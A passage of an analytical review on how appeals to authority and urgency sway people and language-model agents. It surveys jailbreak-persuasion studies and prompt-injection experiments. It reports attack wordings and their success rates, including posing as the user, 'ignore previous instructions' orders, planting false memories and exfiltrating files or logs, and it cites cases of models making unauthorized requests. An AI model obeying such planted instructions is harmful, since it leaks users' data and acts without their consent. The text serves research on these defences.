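People don't predict their own behavior very reliably, as the gap between Hofling's two groups of nurses showed. Williams, Hinds and Joinson also ran focus groups with 32 employees of an engineering firm, who said they relied more on things like whether the sender was authentic than on authority and urgency, the cues that had predicted clicks among the British public employees. Some people who say pressure makes them suspicious may still click on a pushy email on a busy day.

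Urgency and authority may also have a different effect when combined. In one study described in the 2024 survey of persuasion research, authority combined with scarcity was the pairing most likely to arouse suspicion, even in legitimate emails. The study in Pakistan suggests that mentions of risk may make readers more careful, and security warnings can hardly avoid mentioning a risk.

Any test therefore has to allow for an effect in either direction and measure more than the average effect. Suppose urgent wording persuades 10% of all readers to comply when they would otherwise have refused, and leads another 10% to refuse when they would otherwise have complied. The overall compliance rate stays the same, even though the wording has changed the behaviour of one reader in five.

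### Warnings that people stop noticing

People can also ignore a warning without suspecting anything, because they have seen it repeatedly. This weakening of a response through repetition is called habituation. In 2015, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetitions. Warnings that varied in appearance held attention better.

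In 2018, Vance and colleagues extended this work and found that attention to warnings declined over a five-day workweek but partly recovered overnight. They also tracked for three weeks how people responded to warnings about app permissions when installing apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the appearance of the warnings varied.

Some warnings remain effective even when they are familiar. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's encryption certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. For warnings about malicious software and phishing sites, the rate was below 25% in both browsers. Encryption warnings often appear on harmless sites, so people have many chances to learn that ignoring them does no damage.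 The difference between the browsers suggests that the design of the warning also matters.

A warning can even draw attention to the threat. Sommestad and Karlzén mention a study in which a chief security officer told employees to ignore a phishing email, and many then clicked its link. The researchers suspected that the employees clicked out of curiosity.

Falling for a cue once does not reliably protect people from it later either. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, anyone who clicked a simulated phishing link saw a page of advice. Clicking still raised the chance of clicking in the next campaign by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, after adjusting for some people clicking more than others. In the model that gave the higher figure, the increase was 4.1 points when the next email shared none of the same persuasion cues and 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. The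 tendency to click again was stronger after urgent emails and slightly weaker after emails that claimed authority. Seeing one false claim of authority may make the next easier to recognize, while a new deadline can still rush people.

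## Do appeals to authority and urgency work on a model in conversation?

Researchers have run versions of these persuasion experiments on language models. Often, the user asks for something the model would normally refuse and cites an expert's approval or a deadline.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Yi Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from the social sciences and had a language model use them to reword harmful requests. Within ten attempts per request, the reworded versions succeeded more than 92% of the time against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A success rate of about 22% per attempt would produce that figure if the attempts were independent. Those models are now long out of date. The rewording also often gave the request an innocent-sounding purpose, so the models were no longer responding to quite the same request.

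### The same request with and without the cue

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasion affects how often GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, complies with a request. The study covered the seven principles of persuasion that Robert Cialdini, a co-author, now lists: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). The user asked the model either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to synthesize lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, the researchers wrote one version that used it and a control version that made the same request in a similar length and tone. They ran each version 1,000 times per request, for 28,000 conversations in all, and had a language model judge whether GPT-4o mini had complied.

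Compliance averaged 33.3% in the control conversations and 72.0% in the persuasive ones. In the authority conversations, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from a man with no knowledge of AI. Citing the famous developer raised compliance from 31.9% to 72.4% for the insult request and from 4.7% to 95.2% for the drug request. In the scarcity conversations, the user said that the model had only 60 seconds to help, or an infinite amount of time in the control. Because this is a deadline, it also tests urgency. Compliance rose from 13.2% to 85.1% for the insult request and from 47.9% to 77.0% for the drug request.

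The authority control was not really neutral, because an endorsement from someone ignorant might have made the model less likely to comply and so exaggerated the effect of authority. The commitment control, which was the bare request, allows a rough check. GPT-4o mini complied with the bare request 18.8% of the time for the insult and 0.7% for the drug. Both rates are lower than with the ignorant man's endorsement, so his endorsement probably did not reduce compliance.

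The same check makes the deadline seem less effective. GPT-4o mini answered the drug question 47.9% of the time when told it had infinite time, compared with 0.7% when asked the question alone. The scarcity conversations had two turns, and in the published example the model agreed to help before it knew what the user wanted. The commitment technique also works by getting a small "yes" first, so this opening may have raised compliance on the drug question more than the deadline did.

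None of the seven control versions was meant to be persuasive, but compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across them. The rate was highest when the user called humans impressive and then asked for a favour. Incidental wording can therefore matter as much as the principles. Because each principle had only one wording, it's hard to know how much of the effect came from authority and how much from that particular sentence. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 to 28 percentage points, and only commitment consistently kept its place in the ranking.

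A pilot on the larger GPT-4o covered 49 combinations of request and persuasion principle. GPT-4o always complied with the control version in 12 of them, and never complied with either the control or the persuasive version in 10. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Averaged over all 49, the gain was at most 6 percentage points.

### Does the effect hold on later models?

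The effect persists, but it is smaller. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. The researchers asked for help synthesizing six regulated substances and again paired each persuasion principle with a matched control. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

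The authority test was better controlled this time. The user described a scene in which the model was a chemistry student standing near Marie Curie and a woman who was a stranger. Both versions mentioned both women and differed only in which one asked the question. In the scarcity test, the request looked like a message from one program to another, and the urgent version added a countdown to a system shutdown.

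| Study and request | Cue | Compliance in control | Compliance with cue | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, insult | Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 40.5 |
| 2025, lidocaine | Authority | 4.7% | 95.2% | 90.5 |
| 2025, insult | Deadline | 13.2% | 85.1% | 71.9 |
| 2025, lidocaine | Deadline | 47.9% | 77.0% | 29.1 |
| 2026, six substances | Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| 2026, six substances | Deadline | 54% | 63% | 9 |

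Newer models may be harder to persuade, and their written reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, in one case describing the user as trying to "butter me up". But the requests and the wording of the cues also changed between the two studies, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the models.

The researchers also chose the six substances after a pilot, keeping those that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. That was sensible, because a cue can't raise compliance that is already at 100%, and may have no visible effect on a request that the model refuses every time. But it also means the 16-point gain applies to borderline requests, and might be much smaller for requests that the models firmly refuse.

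### Orders in a hospital

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*. They told 20 models to act as hospital staff and gave them multiple-choice decisions in which some options were unsafe, such as proceeding without a patient's consent. Each case appeared in a neutral version and under six kinds of pressure, including an order from a superior and a shortage of time. They collected about 10 million answers.

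The models chose an unsafe option in 14.3% of neutral cases and 16.0% of cases with an order from a superior. The second-highest rate, 15.3%, was for cases with assurances that someone else would take responsibility. The rate for urgent cases must therefore have been between 14.3% and 15.3%, so urgency added at most one percentage point. With 10 million answers, even a very small difference is statistically significant.

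The content of the case mattered far more than the pressure. Some cases paired a real hospital discharge note with a request to go against its recommendation, for instance to save work by not arranging a follow-up visit. The models chose unsafely 44.4% of the time in these cases even in the neutral version, and no kind of pressure raised this above 48.6%. A short reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe lowered the rate from 46.6% to 24.5%, averaged over all versions. A tester who looked only at the cases with an order from a superior might have blamed obedience to authority for unsafe choices that were nearly as common without the order.

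### A chief executive against a system message

Claimed authority could also compete with the formal ranking of instructions. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Illusion* that signals of social rank influence models more than whether an instruction appears in a system or user message.

Geng and colleagues combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory instructions, such as writing at least ten sentences or fewer than five. They put one instruction in the system message, which should take priority, and the other in the user's message. They tested each pair in both arrangements, for a total of 1,200 test cases, and used a program to check which instruction the model had followed. The six models, all from 2024, followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it, but followed the system message only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on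 average when the two conflicted. The two OpenAI models did best. When they pointed out the conflict, they almost never followed the user's instruction, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

In the social version, the user's message contained both instructions, one of them from a higher-status source. The pairs included a chief executive and an intern, an expert and a non-expert, and a majority and a minority. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Siqi Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three of the open models, which followed the higher-status instruction in 31% to 61% of cases and the system message in only 4% to 18%.

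The large gap does not show that the models deferred to the chief executive. A model that ignored status and always followed one of the two instructions would pick the chief executive's about half the time, which is within the range for the three models. Measuring deference also requires knowing how often they followed the intern. The low figures for the system message more strongly support a different conclusion, that these models gave that message little weight. No test directly set a system message against a chief executive quoted by the user.

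A fair test of rank compares the same instruction with and without the higher rank. *How Language Models Choose Sides* included such a control, with both instructions in the same kind of message. Of the eight models tested, some followed an instruction more often when it came from the system, some were barely affected, and others followed it less often. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the chief executive test, was the clearest example of the last group. It sided with the system in only 10% of conflicts, so almost any other signal would look powerful by comparison.

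### A professor endorses the wrong answer

In the experiments so far, researchers asked models to do something. Appeals to authority might also change what a model believes, and even an agent that obeys only its user can make mistakes because of a false belief.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested an appeal to authority on 398 multiple-choice questions. One version of the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor of the subject had reviewed the question and believed a particular answer, which was always wrong. DeepSeek-14B, a small open reasoning model, chose the professor's answer 112 times. Without the endorsement, it had answered 48 of those questions correctly and 64 incorrectly, so the endorsement plausibly changed a right answer into a wrong one in about 12% of all the questions.

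The same wrong answer had less effect when the prompt presented it as the user's own opinion. On one history question, the model abandoned the right answer when the wrong one came from the professor, but not when it came from the user. The professor's opinion also swayed QwQ-32B, another open model, more than the user's did on the same 48 questions.

It can be reasonable to change an answer because an expert disagrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model thinks answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B, C and D have 10% each. It also believes that professors are right 90% of the time and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the other answers. If a professor really chose C, the probability of C rises to

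$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.0333} \approx 75\%.$$

A careful reasoner would switch to C if a professor had really chosen it. DeepSeek-14B had no way to check that, whereas an agent can often check a security warning.

### Why a web page is a different case

These results make it plausible that an official-sounding web page could sway an agent, but they don't measure how much. A user is entitled to ask a model for things, and the model helps by default unless the request is harmful. An appeal to authority only has to make the model less likely to refuse, and sometimes it should. If a user really is a nurse, for example, that may be a good reason to answer a question about drug doses. A web page isn't entitled to instruct an agent, so its official tone has to make the agent either forget this or believe something false.

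Refusing a harmful request also takes a different skill from ignoring a planted one. To refuse to explain a drug synthesis, a model has to recognize that the content is dangerous. The attacker's package in the failing build looks like any other package, so the model has to notice who is asking for it and whether the programmer would want it. A model could be very good at one and poor at the other. A cue might therefore have a larger effect in retrieved text than in conversation, because a harmless-looking request gives the model no reason to refuse. But the effect might be smaller if the model has learned to ignore instructions in tool outputs, or if a page that claims authority over the reader's agent looks suspicious.

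The starting rates are also very different. In the 2026 persuasion study, appeals to authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, which multiplies the odds of complying by about 1.6. In the public injection competition, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.5% of the time overall. A cue that multiplied those odds by 1.6 would raise the success rate to only about 0.8%. The odds might not change by the same factor, but we clearly shouldn't expect a 10-point rise.

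*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested appeals that came from another agent, which had no power to approve anything, instead of from the user. The recipient, the small open model Qwen3-4B, was preparing a factual brief. In one test, the other agent asked it to mark an unsupported figure as verified. It refused in all 60 trials with neutral wording and in all 60 in which the other agent claimed an official role. The claim had no visible effect, but 60 trials with one small model are too few to show that the model is immune to authority. In another test, the other agent pressed for an action that the user had not approved. Qwen3-4B requested the action in all 60 trials with each wording, so the authority claim could not have raised the rate. Reminding the model of an earlier, narrower agreement did sway it, raising the number of unauthorized requests from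 26 in 60 trials to 58 in 60, although the user's permissions had not changed.

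## Does urgent or official wording beat neutral wording when the request stays the same?

A fair comparison requires showing the same agent two versions of a planted instruction in retrieved text that differ only in the urgent or official wording. Six experiments from 2026 come close to this. Urgent or official wording often worked much better than a bare instruction, but there is little evidence that it worked better than a clear, ordinary request that gave a reason.

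### An official order against a plain note

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 20 office tasks, such as listing the week's meetings or summarizing a financial report. The tools were simulated, and the first one's output contained an attacker's instruction, such as to forward the calendar to an outside address. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's address or other target appeared in a tool call that would carry out an action.

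Rashidi worded each instruction in four ways and tried each version once. The official version typically announced a system update or a compliance requirement and demanded immediate action. It succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (60%), while a short, neutral note asking for the action succeeded in 5 (25%). A friendly version, which said that forwarding the information would make the answer more complete, succeeded in 11 (55%). A "persona" version, which told the agent it was now in a special mode for passing on data, succeeded most often, in 15 (75%).

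The official wording beat the neutral wording by 35 percentage points, but 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are 38.7% to 78.1% and 11.2% to 46.9%. Newcombe's method combines them into an interval for the difference, in percentage points:

$$35 - \sqrt{(60-38.7)^2+(46.9-25)^2} \approx 4, \qquad 35 + \sqrt{(78.1-60)^2+(25-11.2)^2} \approx 58.$$

The official wording therefore probably helped, but the gain could be very small or very large. Rashidi used Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small samples, and got p = 0.054, close enough to the conventional cut-off of 0.05 that the result of a single trial could move it to the other side. When Rashidi reran the official wording with a higher limit on the number of steps, it succeeded 13 times, and comparing 13 successes with 5 gives p = 0.025.

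Both calculations also treat the two sets of trials as unrelated, although both sets used the same 20 tasks. Comparing the wordings task by task would give a p-value between 0.016 and 0.14, depending on how often both wordings succeeded on the same task.

A bigger problem is that the official version differed from the note in several ways. It combined authority with urgency, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also declared the agent's earlier instructions void and asked for everything the agent had seen, while the note asked only for "this information". Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

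Another possible explanation is that the bare note did badly mainly because it gave the agent no reason to act. The friendly version did give a reason, and it succeeded almost as often as the official version even though it claimed no authority and set no deadline.

Rashidi found and corrected two bugs before the analysis, one of which had counted five failures as successes across the whole project. At least one inconsistency remains. The paper reports that no wording succeeded on five tasks, including two of the four deletion tasks, but it also reports three successes on deletion tasks for the friendly wording.

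Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the officially worded instruction in 20 trials. In nine of these it called no tool, so it never saw the instruction. Zero successes in the other 11 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%. Rashidi didn't try the neutral wording on Haiku, so the result can't show whether wording affects that model.

The instruction's position mattered at least as much as its wording. Moving the official-sounding version from the first tool's output to the second tool's cut its success rate on GPT-4o mini from 60% to 20%, mostly because the agent often finished the task without using the second tool.

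### A bare instruction is easy to beat

In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured what each part of a planted instruction added. They hid the instruction in the description of an outside tool, which an agent reads when deciding which tools to use. The instruction was to send a record of the agent's work, including the user's question and the agent's answer, to a logging tool the attacker controlled.

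With GPT-4o working on GitHub tasks, urgent wording raised the success rate about as much as an ordinary detail about timing. The bare instruction succeeded 12.4% of the time. Adding urgency raised this to 27.1%, while a phrase that only specified when to make the record raised it to 26.0%. A claim that the record was needed for compliance raised it to 29.8%.

The timing phrase did have an advantage unrelated to persuasion. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the logging tool after its last legitimate tool call and immediately before its answer. Telling the agent when to act helped it meet that condition.

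Hu and colleagues grouped urgency with other kinds of pressure, such as forbidding the agent to skip the step. Adding pressure raised the success rate by 5 to 36 percentage points, depending on what else the instruction contained. Instructions with pressure and timing succeeded 62.4% of the time, but those with pressure and a reason but no timing succeeded only 34.3% of the time. Instructions with timing and a reason succeeded 57.6% of the time, and adding pressure raised that rate to 66.8%.

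These figures are less precise than they look because each is the best result among several variants, and each variant had only three wordings, which GPT-4o generated. For the two best timing phrases, the success rates of the three wordings had standard deviations of 14 and 18 points, so the differences between 26%, 27% and 30% are too small to interpret.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of neutral version can matter. They studied assistants that remember facts about users between conversations. They planted text in documents to make an assistant save a false fact, such as a preference for a certain brand. In one experiment, they tried five styles of wording on the same 30 cases. Each style had four small variations in layout, which made little difference. The table gives the share of trials in which the assistant saved the false fact.

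| Style of planted text | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save the fact | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent, commanding request | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Conversational request to remember it | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Minimal note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect hint | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Either the minimal note or the explicit request could serve as the neutral version, and the choice changes the result. The urgent request beat the minimal note by at least 90 points on Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, but it did no better than the explicit request on any of the three models.

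On Haiku, the urgent request succeeded in 17 of 120 trials and the explicit request in 29. Those 120 trials reuse the same 30 cases, so the gap may be chance. The explicit request also isn't perfectly neutral, because its main version posed as a note from the user. Posing as the user is a stronger claim of authority than most official titles, since the user is entitled to give the assistant instructions.

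In the failing build, the neutral page already contains a clear request and a reason for it. If the pattern in these experiments holds for coding agents, adding the banner and the deadline might not make the page much more persuasive.

### Tests with no room for an effect

Boots matched the two versions much more closely in its tests of appeals from another agent. In these tests, a claimed official role had no visible effect on Qwen3-4B. Each of 60 blocks contained eight trials built on the same material. Four trials asked the model to mark a figure as verified, and varied whether the message claimed the official role and whether the record needed to verify the figure was present. The other four asked for an action, such as publishing the brief, and varied the official role and whether the user had approved the action.

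The trials with approval help to explain why Qwen3-4B always requested the unapproved action, whatever the wording. It requested the action in all of those trials too, so its requests apparently didn't depend on whether the user had approved.

Its refusals to verify the unsupported figure are also inconclusive. Even if the 60 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 6%. The trials could easily have missed a small effect of authority that would matter for a well-defended agent.

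The test of the earlier agreement had more room to show a difference. The reminder raised the rate of unauthorized requests from 43.3% to 96.7%, an increase of 53.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 41.7 to 65.0). In 32 of the 60 pairs, only the version with the reminder led to an unauthorized request, and there were no pairs in which only the version without it did.

This is the clearest effect of wording in any of the six experiments, but its cause is uncertain. One version reminded Qwen3-4B of the agreement, while the other asked it to review the proposal on its merits, which may have made it more careful. With no earlier agreement, Qwen3-4B made the unauthorized request in all 60 trials, so 43.3% was unusually low. The reminder may have removed caution that the neutral wording, or the agreement itself, had introduced. In the published example, the reminder also mentioned the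 external release, which the neutral message did not.

In a separate experiment with 80 blocks, Boots compared ways of helping the agent judge such requests. Qwen3-4B made an unauthorized request in 47.5% of attacks when only the sender's identity was confirmed. Showing the model where the reports had come from raised the rate to 76.25%. Giving it instructions to check evidence and permission, along with the results of a trusted software check, lowered the rate to 15%. The agent completed all 80 harmless tasks in every setup, including 40 that required an approved action.

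Boots could not explain why accurate information about sources made matters worse. Perhaps the model treated a well-documented source as permission to act, the same confusion that a false claim of authority is meant to create. The more successful arrangement combined instructions with trusted checks, so either could have produced the improvement. Separate software blocked every unauthorized request, so the agent's mistakes never led to a release.

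### Changing one feature of an error message

In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) planted instructions in error messages. They argued that an agent expects an error to come with advice on how to fix it, so it might follow an instruction there that it would question elsewhere. In their test, an agent searching a codebase received an expired-login error with an instruction to email a list of the workspace's files to an outside address before trying again.

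Patel and Pai made new versions of this starting message that each changed one feature, such as the type of error, the number of official markers (including reference numbers and policy codes), the level of urgency or the position of the instruction. The table shows whether each model emailed the file list in response to four of the messages.

| Message | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3-Coder |
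|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting message | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| With moderate official markers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| With medium urgency | No | No | Yes | No |
| With the instruction in the middle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The starting message, which had no official markers and low urgency, serves as the neutral version. Patel and Pai report that more authority and more urgency worked only on models already inclined to comply. Compared with the starting message, however, official markers changed the results for two models, in opposite directions. Urgency changed the result only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stopped complying. GLM-5.1 complied with both altered messages, but it had also complied with the original.

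Even these comparisons may be mostly noise. Patel and Pai don't give the number of trials per message, but their totals imply that each message either always worked on a given model or never did, as would happen if they tried each message once per model. In that case, a model that complies only some of the time could produce a change from "yes" to "no" even if the wording had no effect.

The same problem affects the most striking result, that an instruction in the middle of the message worked on all four models. The models' overall compliance rates ranged from 23% for GPT-5.5 to 67% for GLM-5.1. At those rates, if wording made no difference, a given message would work on all four about 3% of the time. The first round had nine altered messages, so the chance that at least one would work on all four is about 22%. The successful message also had an extra sentence after the instruction, a promise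 that the system would try to recover automatically once the agent complied. That promise, rather than the instruction's position, may have made the instruction more convincing.

To test the idea behind the study, Patel and Pai also used ordinary, successful search results containing instructions to send data to the same address. Averaged over the four models, these instructions worked 16.7% of the time, compared with 50% for the starting error message. But the texts also differed in wording and in the reason they gave for sending the data. Qwen3-Coder showed the opposite pattern, complying with two of the three ordinary texts and refusing the error message.

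The models' written reasoning offers some support for the idea. In a follow-up with 15 trials per condition, GLM-5.1 described the instruction as a necessary step in 53% of the trials where it appeared in a structured error message, and in none where it appeared as plain text. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused when it raised the possibility of an attack in its reasoning, and never mentioned security there when it complied. GPT-5.5, however, flagged the instruction as suspicious in 44% of the cases where it complied.

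Patel and Pai also tried their messages on two production coding tools, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI Codex running GPT-5.5. Both resisted every message and identified the instruction as an attempt to steal data, even though the same models had complied with some of the messages when run outside these tools. Each project contained a file of instructions for the agent, and the coding tools required the user's approval for certain commands. Both also had built-in file search, so the agent could carry on without the broken tool. The test doesn't show which of these protected them, or whether they would still have resisted if the broken tool had been essential.

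### When pressure gives the sender away

The experiments so far mostly test whether pressure makes an agent more compliant. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found signs that it makes agents that manage an inbox less compliant. They had a language model write phishing emails from instructions that favoured appeals to an existing task or agreement. They then removed those appeals from the instructions, or replaced them with authority and urgency, and generated new emails.

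Each of the three versions produced 12 phishing emails. An agent handled an email safely if it reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. GPT-5.4 safely handled 3 of the original emails, which appealed to an existing task. It safely handled 7 when those appeals were removed and all 12 when authority and urgency replaced them. Gemini 3.5 Flash safely handled 8, 11 and 12, respectively.

The fall in compliance means little, because GPT-5.4 had complied with only two of the original emails and Gemini with one. GPT-5.4's improvement in detection, from 7 phishing emails to 12, is stronger evidence (p = 0.04), so the added pressure may have made the emails easier to recognize. But the emails were new each time and may have differed in more than their style of persuasion. Judging by the scores, GPT-5.4 also dismissed five legitimate emails in the batch where it caught every phishing email,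 so it may have become more suspicious of all emails, including real security warnings.

A larger comparison, covering 180 evaluations, points the same way. Agents were less likely to miss a phishing email that used urgency (a correlation of −0.20) or authority (−0.15), and more likely to miss one that appealed to an existing task (+0.24). These are only correlations, and a language model judged which techniques each email used, but they fit the large effect that the earlier agreement had on Qwen3-4B. They also resemble the results for people, who found generic phishing emails easier to spot when the sender applied pressure. An email that continues familiar work may be harder to question than one that demands immediate obedience.

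### The comparisons side by side

None of the six experiments compared all four types of message: only official, only urgent, both, and neither. Hu and colleagues come closest, because they tested urgency and a compliance reason separately and then combined a reason with pressure. Their result for the combination was 34.3%, only slightly higher than the 27.1% and 29.8% for the separate cues, which suggests that the cues' effects partly overlap. The table lists the conclusions that each design supports.

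| Study | Held fixed | Varied | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidi | Model, tasks, target and required tool | The whole wording of the instruction | An official, urgent order probably beats a bare note on GPT-4o mini, but the cause could be authority, urgency or the order to ignore earlier instructions |
| Hu and colleagues | Model, tasks and logging tool | Phrases added to a bare instruction | Urgency helps on GPT-4o, but about as much as a reason or a timing phrase |
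| Pulipaka and colleagues | The 30 cases and the false facts | Style of request | Urgent wording far outperforms a minimal note on two models, but not an explicit request |
| Boots | Facts, request, evidence and permissions | One clause | An official role had no visible effect on Qwen3-4B, in tests where compliance was already 0% or 100% |
| Patel and Pai | Task and requested action | One intended feature of an error message | Responses differ between models, but probably too few trials to credit any one feature |
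| Tan and colleagues | Email-writing model and receiving agents | Persuasion style, in newly written emails | Authority and urgency together may make phishing easier to detect, but compliance was too rare to compare |

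## Which cues appear in the attacks that succeed?

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, about a quarter of both the successful and the failed attacks claimed urgency, so these figures are not good evidence that urgency works. Other large studies have a similar problem, because they record which cues the attackers used but include no neutral version for comparison. They can still show how cues compare with each other and which other features of an attack seem to matter more.

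### Posing as the user

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated tools that many later studies have used. It covers office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, and combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The researchers tried four wordings of the planted instruction on GPT-4o.

One wording listed the attacker's task as a to-do item. Another told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and a third did the same more emphatically, with a label in capitals marking the message as important. The last posed as a message from the user. It addressed the model by name, politely asked it to do the attacker's task before the original one, and ended with the user's name.

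Liang, Hu and colleagues tried similar wordings on DeepSeek-V3.1 while testing a defence in *SIEVE* (revised 2026). They replaced the emphatic order with an imitation system message. The table gives the success rates without the defence.

| Wording | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| To-do item | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Order to ignore previous instructions | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Emphatic order to ignore previous instructions | 5.7% | not tested |
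| Imitation system message | not tested | 2.6% |
| Message posing as the user | 47.7% | 41.3% |

Debenedetti and colleagues also give a figure of 57.7% for GPT-4o and the user's message. However, 47.7% is more likely to be right, because they report that choosing the best of the four wordings for each task raised the success rate by about 10 points, to 57.55%.

Sounding important made these attacks only slightly more successful. Compared with the to-do item, the emphatic order succeeded only two percentage points more often on GPT-4o, and the imitation system message only 0.3 points more often on DeepSeek-V3.1. Posing as the user worked far better, perhaps because the user has real authority.

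The message that claimed to come from the user may also have succeeded because it was polite and let the agent finish the original task afterwards, whereas the orders to ignore previous instructions told the agent to abandon that task. Nobody tested the same message without the claim, so the table doesn't show how much the claim contributed.

In a test of different names, the message succeeded 45.8% of the time when it referred only to "the user" and "the model", almost as often as with both correct names. The attacker therefore didn't need to know any names, but using a wrong one roughly halved the success rate, to 23.2% for the user's name and 23.7% for the model's.

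Liang and colleagues describe the user's message as urgent, although it contains no deadline or threat of harm. Someone who counted cues from such descriptions could attribute the attack's success to urgency, when the claim of permission probably contributed more.

### Seven ways to persuade a web agent

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* compares persuasion techniques more systematically. It uses 18 tasks, such as checking a calendar event or collecting restaurant reviews, on copies of six popular websites. The attacker places text somewhere an outsider could edit, such as a review, to get the agent to click a button or a link.

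Each text combined one of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five methods developed for manipulating language models. Six models from 2025 received all 35 combinations on every task, and 948 of the 3,780 attempts (25%) succeeded. Each principle's success rate is therefore based on 540 attempts.

| Principle | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 172 | 31.9% |
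| Consistency | 170 | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 24.8% |
| Authority | 130 | 24.1% |
| Scarcity | 130 | 24.1% |
| Liking | 113 | 20.9% |
| Unity | 99 | 18.3% |

Authority and scarcity had slightly below-average success rates. The authority text imitated an administrator's policy notice and said that accepting some terms was legally required. The scarcity text said that access to the information would soon expire, so it is also an urgency cue. Social proof, which claimed that other users had already completed the step, had a success rate 7.8 percentage points higher than authority. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap would be about 2 to 13 points.

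The comparison is fair in that every principle was tested with the same tasks, models and manipulation methods. But there was no version without a principle, so the persuasive messages were compared only with each other. An official notice could come fourth of the seven and still be much more effective than plain text. The ranking also depends on how well the researchers worded each principle.

The averages hide differences between models. Authority worked best against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, while social proof and consistency worked best against GPT-5. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked a button in a fake policy notice, treating acceptance of the terms as necessary to see restaurant reviews. On a related task, it told the user that a friendlier version of the attack looked suspicious. The researchers suggest that its safety training prepared it better for friendly manipulation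 than for official language. That is possible, but two examples are weak evidence, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gave opposite responses in two runs of an identical test.

Success rates varied slightly more between manipulation methods than between principles. Adding a string of odd characters, planting reasoning steps for the agent to follow, and showing examples of earlier compliance each worked about 30% of the time. Role-play worked 20% of the time. Telling the agent to ignore its instructions worked least often, at 15%, and also did badly on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1.

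Changing a link into a button had a much larger effect. In a separate test on one email task, three models each received 35 texts with a button and the same 35 with a link. They clicked the button in 46% to 66% of cases and the link in 6% to 9%.

Attacks also succeeded more often when they mentioned the user's task. The researchers changed no more than a fifth of each text, replacing general phrases such as "the content" with specific ones such as "the meeting details". Across the six models, successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a restaurant task. The tests covered only three tasks, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results show that a small change to fit the request to the task can matter more than the choice between authority and social proof.

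### What the competitors wrote

The competition provides far more data than either of these studies. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attempts with 27 strategies, averaging about four per attempt. Of the 64,244 attempts that claimed urgency, 3.3% succeeded, as did 3.4% of the 111,270 that impersonated an authority or the user. The most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning for the agent to adopt, worked 4.3% of the time. Threats and rewards worked 4.0% of the time, and emotional appeals 1.6%.

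Based on the published totals, attempts that didn't claim urgency succeeded about 3.1% of the time, and those that didn't impersonate anyone about 3.0%. These rates differ from those of attempts that did by roughly 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively.

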